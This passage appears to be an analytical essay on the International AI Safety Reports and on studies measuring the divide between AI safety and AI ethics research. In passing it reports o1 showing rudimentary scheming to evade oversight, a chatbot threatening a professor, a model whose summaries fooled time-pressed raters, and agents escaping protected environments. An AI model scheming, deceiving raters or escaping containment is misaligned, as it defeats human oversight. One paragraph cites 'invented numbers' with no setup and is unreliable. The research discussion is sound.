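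Every category contains both harms that have already happened and harms that might happen later. Bias and loss of control therefore belong to the same category, as two ways a system can do something nobody intended.

The writers treat bias as an established fact. Image generators depict pilots as men and hairdressers as women, models show racial bias in clinical settings, and language models respond differently to African American English than to standard American English. The remedy remains uncertain. Google's Gemini produced images of German Second World War soldiers with a range of ethnicities, apparently because of an attempt to diversify its output. Mathematical results also suggest that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, which is the difficulty that the lender with two groups of applicants faced.

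It is uncertain whether loss of control will happen at all. The first International AI Safety Report calls it "hypothetical" and describes a broad consensus that the systems of the time were not capable of it. Expert opinion about the next several years ranged from implausible to likely. Loss of control would require a system to have abilities that could defeat human oversight, and to use them. On abilities, the report cites tests in which OpenAI's o1 model showed a rudimentary capacity for scheming, meaning the pursuit of goals by evading oversight. On use, it cites a chatbot that threatened a philosophy professor, and a game-playing program that learned to go to the place where a coin usually lay instead of picking up the coin. It also notes that some mathematical arguments that capable systems will seek power are weak because they assume a system is equally likely to draw any of the possible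 lessons from its training. The report was finished in December 2024, nineteen months before OpenAI's agents escaped from their protected environments.

The sections on privacy, the environment and labour make it harder to claim that present harms are proven and extreme risks are speculation. The key findings list privacy violations among the well-established harms, but the privacy section reports no known evidence that they were widespread. It also warns that leaks can stay hidden for years. The environment section estimates that data centres and networks produce about 1 per cent of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, and that AI accounts for 10 to 28 per cent of the energy that data centres use. That puts AI's share of those emissions between 0.1 and 0.28 per cent, a rough figure because companies disclose so little. On labour, one study found that four months after ChatGPT's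 release, an online marketplace had 2 per cent fewer writing jobs and its writers earned 5.2 per cent less a month. Another estimated that AI could affect 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, but economists disagree about how much work will be lost as a result.

The 2025 edition also contains better evidence for shared causes than the *Science* paper cites. Developers commonly improve a model by having people rate its answers and training it to produce more of what they like. According to the section on bias, this can introduce new prejudices if the raters are not diverse enough. The section on loss of control describes an experiment with raters who were short of time. The model's summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and the raters mistook invented quotations for real ones. In both cases, the model learns what its raters reward, which is not always what people want. The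 report adds that better explanations of a model's decisions could help with malfunctions "ranging from bias and factual inaccuracy to loss of control".

The International AI Safety Reports cover only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many different tasks. They cite programs built for a single task, such as predicting reoffending or allocating health care, as supporting evidence but do not review them. This restriction matters a great deal for AI ethics because many of the field's best-known cases involve single-task programs.

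### What the 2026 edition left out

In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, accused international reports on AI safety of "largely neglecting the critical issues of bias and fairness". They cited the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* as evidence. A new edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared two months after their paper. Comparing the two editions' contents lists is a simple test of the charge. The numbers below are approximate pages per section, counted from the start of one section to the start of the next.

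| Risk | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 |
| Unreliability | 4 | 5 |
| Bias | 8 | no section |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Labour market | 9 | 5 |
| Research gap between countries | 4 | no section |
| Market concentration | 5 | no section |
| Environment | 11 | no section |
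| Privacy | 5 | no section |
| Copyright | 5 | no section |
| Human autonomy | no section | 7 |
| **Total** | **87** | **51** |

The charge is wrong about the edition that Roytburg and Miller cite. Bias had eight pages, only two fewer than loss of control, and the environment had the longest section. Their description fits the 2026 edition much better. That edition dropped the sections on six topics, which together had filled 38 of the 87 pages. The contents list doesn't show whether bias comes up elsewhere in the text, but a footnote confirms that the scope was deliberately narrowed from 2025, when the report "also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright".

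The 2026 edition is about "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In his foreword, Bengio says the team narrowed the scope after extensive consultation. He argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the new focus complements other efforts, including the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio and colleagues also point out that the declaration from the 2023 summit distinguished safety risks "at the 'frontier' of AI" from broader concerns such as fairness, accountability and privacy. An earlier sign of the change came in October 2025, when the first of the shorter updates between editions, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), concentrated on new capabilities and their implications for biological risks, cyber security and the oversight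 of AI systems.

Dividing the work between two international panels is sensible if the other panel does its share. The definition is a less convincing reason to leave out bias. It doesn't exclude harms already happening, since the 2026 edition still covers scams and intimate images made without consent. And the 2025 edition reported that new research on general-purpose models was finding subtler forms of bias, such as treating dialects differently. If capable models produce new kinds of discrimination, those are also risks at the frontier.

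A shortage of people from AI ethics does not explain the narrowing. Raji and Strubell were no longer among the writers, but Shalaleh Rismani, who had presented the taxonomy of sociotechnical harms at AIES, was a core writer. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had signed both 2023 statements, was in the writing group. Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers, had worked with Swoboda and Uuk on the paper that found the distraction argument largely unsupported.

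### Criticism of the scope

Other critics had objected to the 2025 edition for a different reason. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), which appeared a week later, argued that the edition treated safety too narrowly, as a technical problem. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, had earlier co-written a report for the AI Now Institute with Meredith Whittaker. His approach comes from system safety, an engineering discipline that manages hazards across a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators as well as its software.

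The health care algorithm illustrates Dobbe's point, because the danger came from its designers' choice of proxy and not from the software. Someone who files bias under "malfunctions" will tend to look for a fault in the model and may find none. Dobbe argues that safety depends on how and where people use a model, and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He also complains that the report never discusses whether its list of risks is complete or how those risks were chosen. He credits the report for recommending system safety approaches, but regrets that the executive summary omits this advice.

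The 2026 edition partly answers Dobbe, whether or not that was the intention. It renamed the chapter "Technical approaches to risk management" to "Risk management" and added sections on institutional challenges and on making society more resilient. It therefore takes a broader view of how to manage risks, though it covers fewer of them. Bengio gave reasons for the choice of risks. Dobbe was one of the informal reviewers, and Rismani had previously written with him about analysing hazards in AI systems.

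*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Oduro, is the sharpest attack on the scope of AI safety. Serena Oduro works at Data & Society, which joined the critics of the pause letter in 2023. Silva and Oduro draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats the prosperous white man as representative of all humanity. They contend that the scope of AI safety does something similar by determining whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose as mere bias. They argue that this exclusion is not accidental and, following Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, trace the movement's ideas about intelligence to eugenics.

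The history of the International AI Safety Report counts against the strongest version of this argument. The 2025 report reviewed racial bias at length, so the idea of AI safety does not rule out covering the topic. But a single decision about scope was enough to remove the topic a year later. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definition of safety is narrower than the report's. They take their definition from the documents in which AI companies set out how they will manage severe risks, and their criticism is strongest when applied to those documents.

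Those documents resemble the "if-then" commitments that Bengio and his co-authors had called for in *Science*: if a model turns out to have a specified dangerous capability, the company takes specified safety measures. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the 2026 edition. Silva and Oduro find that most of them contain triggers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for discrimination. The same format could cover discrimination too. A company could promise to delay a model that makes many more errors about Black patients than about white ones, just as it promises to delay a model that can help someone make a pathogen. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use, and NVIDIA's requires a review by an independent ethics committee when there is a risk of "unlawful discrimination at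 scale".

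## What studies of papers and experts show about the divide

A small group of writers decides the scope of an international report, so its scope may reveal little about how other researchers work. Two teams have studied the research itself. Roytburg and Miller traced who writes papers with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, scored how much the papers in each field address the other field.

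### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They covered the big conferences on machine learning and language processing as well as FAccT and AIES, but left out preprints, where much AI safety work appears. They chose 114 keywords for AI safety, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 for AI ethics, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". They then used a language model to check whether each paper that matched at least one keyword belonged to either field, which left 6,442 papers.

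A paper's score is the share of its matched keywords that are safety keywords, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. There were 2,874 pure safety papers (a score of 1), 2,959 pure ethics papers (a score of 0) and 609 mixed papers (anything in between). Roytburg and Miller scored authors in the same way, using all their papers. They then built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

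Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. They found that 83.1 per cent of links joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. If authors in groups of about these sizes chose partners at random, only about half the links would stay within a group.

The invented numbers also match the reported figures for each field. Safety authors have 136 links, 73.5 per cent of them within AI safety, and ethics authors have 113, 68 per cent of them within AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller report 73.5 and 68.2 per cent. This match requires every author to belong to one of the two fields, yet 51 per cent of the authors in the network count as mixed. The paper describes the links as joining people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". That cannot be right under its own definitions, because a paper written by a pure safety author and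 a pure ethics author would need a score of both 1 and 0. Presumably Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to the nearer side. If so, many of the people counted in the 83.1 per cent figure had used the vocabulary of both fields.

Another reason to expect a high figure is that the labels come from the same papers as the links. Two people who write a safety paper together both move towards the safety end of the scale, so co-authors would tend to share a label even if they had chosen each other regardless of field. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also removes this built-in similarity, which makes the real network look more divided by comparison.

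The 51 per cent figure is also a poor count of people who work on both ethics and safety. The safety list includes "explainability" and the ethics list includes "transparency", so someone who has only studied how to explain loan refusals could count as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-authored papers it takes to link one author to another. Five or fewer link 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one ethics author and one safety author, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels are assigned at random.

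| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

An ethics author is more likely to reach a safety author within five steps in the network than to reach another ethics author. Part of the apparent gap between the fields therefore arises because AI safety authors are more tightly connected to each other than AI ethics authors are. Cross-field pairs are the worst connected only at three steps, and by seven steps their difference from the average within-field pair is no longer statistically significant.

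Roytburg and Miller find that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields, and conclude that exchange depends on a few people and would collapse without them. But the figure is still 52.9 per cent when the labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from prolific authors who would connect any such network. Their evidence of collapse is weaker still, because the 100 best-connected authors they remove include everyone in the top 1 per cent. The share of paths through that top 1 per cent therefore falls to zero, as it also does in the shuffled networks.

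The separation is probably real, though smaller than the headline figure suggests. The study cannot show whether it is shrinking, because it combines all six years into one network. In the published version, Roytburg and Miller show that output grew from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Two-thirds of the papers date from 2023 or later. A separate network for each year would have shown whether people collaborated more after the letters.

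### How often papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of papers rather than co-authorship, using 3,555 papers up to July 2025, split almost equally between the two fields. For AI ethics, they included everything from the FAccT and AIES conferences since 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they combined an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers with work from 35 laboratories and some individual researchers, including preprints.

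They gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4.

| Score | Engagement with the other field | Integration of the two fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never addresses it | Stays within one field, or treats the other only as an opponent |
| 2 | Names or cites it in passing | Uses topics or techniques from both, but only in passing or as tools |
| 3 | Discusses its positions at length | Argues that the two fields' concerns are connected |
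| 4 | Makes it the central topic | Builds a joint definition, method or proposal |

Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, which gives four modes of engagement. The percentages below are shares of each field's papers, excluding 19 with no full text online.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
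| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

In compartmentalized coexistence, researchers put both fields' concerns side by side and avoid the arguments between them. In radical confrontation, they attack the other field's position. In critical bridging, they address the disagreements and still build something that serves both fields, while acknowledging that some disputes remain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging for problems the fields share, but do not recommend it everywhere. Confrontation can show whose evidence a field takes seriously, and coexistence lets a coalition present a united front to regulators before it has settled its differences.

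Overall, 95.4 per cent of the papers fall under disengagement, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define as a "deliberate refusal" to engage. Their scores cannot show whether a lack of engagement is deliberate, and someone who improves a robot's handling of noisy data may have no reason to mention discrimination. Working on the other field's topics does not count as engagement under their rules, so an ethics paper about training chatbots on human ratings gets the lowest engagement score unless it discusses AI safety as a field. A quarter of ethics papers and 40 per cent of safety papers refer to the other field at least once, usually in passing. The study does not compare these results with how often researchers in other neighbouring fields discuss each other, which would help in interpreting them.

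Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded work that presents itself as "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into AI safety, although they call it a natural candidate for bridging the divide. Including this work would probably have raised the count above 59. The exclusion also shows a drawback of sorting everyone into two camps, a division that Bristow and colleagues had rejected as too simple.

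### A language model as judge

OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna assigned the scores, because two people could not easily read 3,500 papers in full. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes, and 100 chosen at random from the rest. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was mediocre, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration.

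Where their scores differed from the model's, they read its explanations and changed their own scores if persuaded. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62. They cite these figures as validation, but raters who have read the model's explanations are no longer an independent check on it. The earlier pair of figures, from before the scores were revised, is a better guide to how far two careful readers would differ.

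The sample of 100 is also too small to establish the exact number of bridging papers. Even if the model had classified all 100 correctly, an error rate of 3 per cent among the disengaged papers would remain possible. That would mean about 100 overlooked papers, compared with 163 found in the three rarer modes together. The conclusion that most papers ignore the other field would still clearly hold.

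### Where the fields meet

Most radical confrontation papers come from AI ethics, which has 26 compared with 6 from AI safety. Some of these papers argue that people who fear loss of control overestimate how well AI systems work, and others make the distraction argument. AI safety has twice AI ethics' share of coexistence papers and nearly twice its share of bridging papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the coexistence papers may be a response to calls for a more sociotechnical approach to safety. The differences between the fields may also arise because FAccT and AIES publish critical essays, while much of the safety collection is technical work with little room for polemic.

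The two fields engage most directly on human values. About 30 per cent of both bridging and confrontation papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. The pattern is similar for reward modelling, in which a system learns from people's judgements what to aim for. Bridging papers typically apply this safety technique to an ethics question, such as whose values a chatbot should learn. Confrontation papers dispute this use of the technique, for example by questioning whether many people's conflicting values can be combined into one target.

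AI ethics and AI safety do not engage with each other on technical robustness, the ability of a system to withstand unusual inputs and attacks. A fifth of the disengaged papers work on it, but none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontation papers does. At the same rate, about 12 of the bridging papers would.

This is a missed opportunity, because a safeguard that serves one field can damage what the other is trying to protect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a 2021 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, which noted that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups. For example, a filter that blocks insults may also block harmless sentences that mention a minority. Someone has to test both effects on the same model, and neither field has much reason to do so alone.

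Public oversight comes up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety, often as a call for independent audits or incident reports, but in only 1 of the 21 from AI ethics. This gap is more surprising because AI ethics researchers developed many of the existing auditing methods, and supporters of an alliance listed audits among the policies they thought both sides could accept. The numbers are small, and a second language model did this classification without an independent human check. The finding suggests that ethics researchers write about audits mainly for their own field.

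### Whether the two literatures are growing more alike

The four modes and the co-authorship network each describe the period as a whole. In an appendix, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how similar the two fields' papers were in each year, which the other study did not do. They used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each year, they paired every ethics paper with every safety paper and averaged the pairs' cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

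The average rose over time. A comparison of each year's papers in one field with the other field's average over the whole period showed that safety papers moved closer to the ethics average, while ethics papers did not move comparably towards the safety average.

This is the most direct evidence that the divide is narrowing, and it fits the finding that AI safety has more papers that integrate the two fields. But it measures wording and subject matter, which can converge without either side reading the other's work. In 2018 a safety researcher might have studied a simulated robot in a maze while an ethics researcher studied credit scores. By 2024 both might have been studying the same chatbot, which alone would have made their abstracts more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also suggest that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform. They don't test whether the trend is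 larger than chance would produce, and they treat the chart as background to their main analysis.

### What experts worry about

Researchers may hold views that never appear in their papers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, see how others answered and why, and may then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable harm, such as a global collapse of democracy.

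Assuming no new safeguards, the experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The average ratings for these five ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so their order means little. Even with cost-effective safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. The last three are familiar concerns in AI ethics, so AI ethics also deals with possible catastrophes.

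The ratings are weaker evidence of agreement between the fields. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and just 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm. If specialists tend to overrate their subject's importance, the final list could combine two sets of worries even if no one accepted the other side's. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, the answers varied widely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by concentration of power with 23.5 per cent.

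However, the participants do not look like two separate groups. The average participant claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks, and 100 participants claimed expertise in discrimination and 120 in dangerous capabilities. People who volunteer for a survey covering every kind of AI risk may have unusually broad interests.

A smaller study suggests that researchers differ more over methods than over forecasts. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. They grouped the researchers by main area into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative (mostly philosophical) work, though 77 of the 93 identified with more than one. The survey described four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction. On average, respondents rated these two as the most severe, and severity ratings did not differ between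 areas.

The interviewed researchers also differed over methods. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. They also saw less advantage than sociotechnical researchers did in studying people directly rather than running automated tests. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be "easier to manipulate" than numbers. Funding also affects which studies researchers can do. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had abandoned a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant. For a student with a technical supervisor and three years of funding, staying within the field may be the only feasible choice.

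### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

Bo and colleagues recruited participants mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a professional body whose name and mission combine the two fields. People who attend such a conference are probably more open to the other side than colleagues who don't, so the agreement about severity may not hold across either field.

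The IASEAI conference attracts researchers from universities, companies, non-profits and governments. Unlike FAccT and AIES, it has a substantial technical AI safety community. Roytburg and Miller published their network study in the proceedings of the second conference, in 2026, and welcomed IASEAI as a first attempt at unification. But they noted that its call for papers still tended to separate safety and ethics into different tracks. They suggested joint tracks, review panels drawn from both sides, and workshops that would require technical and social scientists to write papers together.

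Some of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed had similar reservations. They valued the conference but felt that it leaned towards AI safety because, as a governance researcher explained, "the safety groups have money and presence". A sociotechnical researcher said the opportunities for bridging "didn't quite work this year". These are the impressions of a few participants, and nobody has yet scored the conference's papers as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored the wider literature. On this evidence, IASEAI has brought researchers from the two fields together, but its programme is closer to compartmentalized coexistence than to critical bridging.
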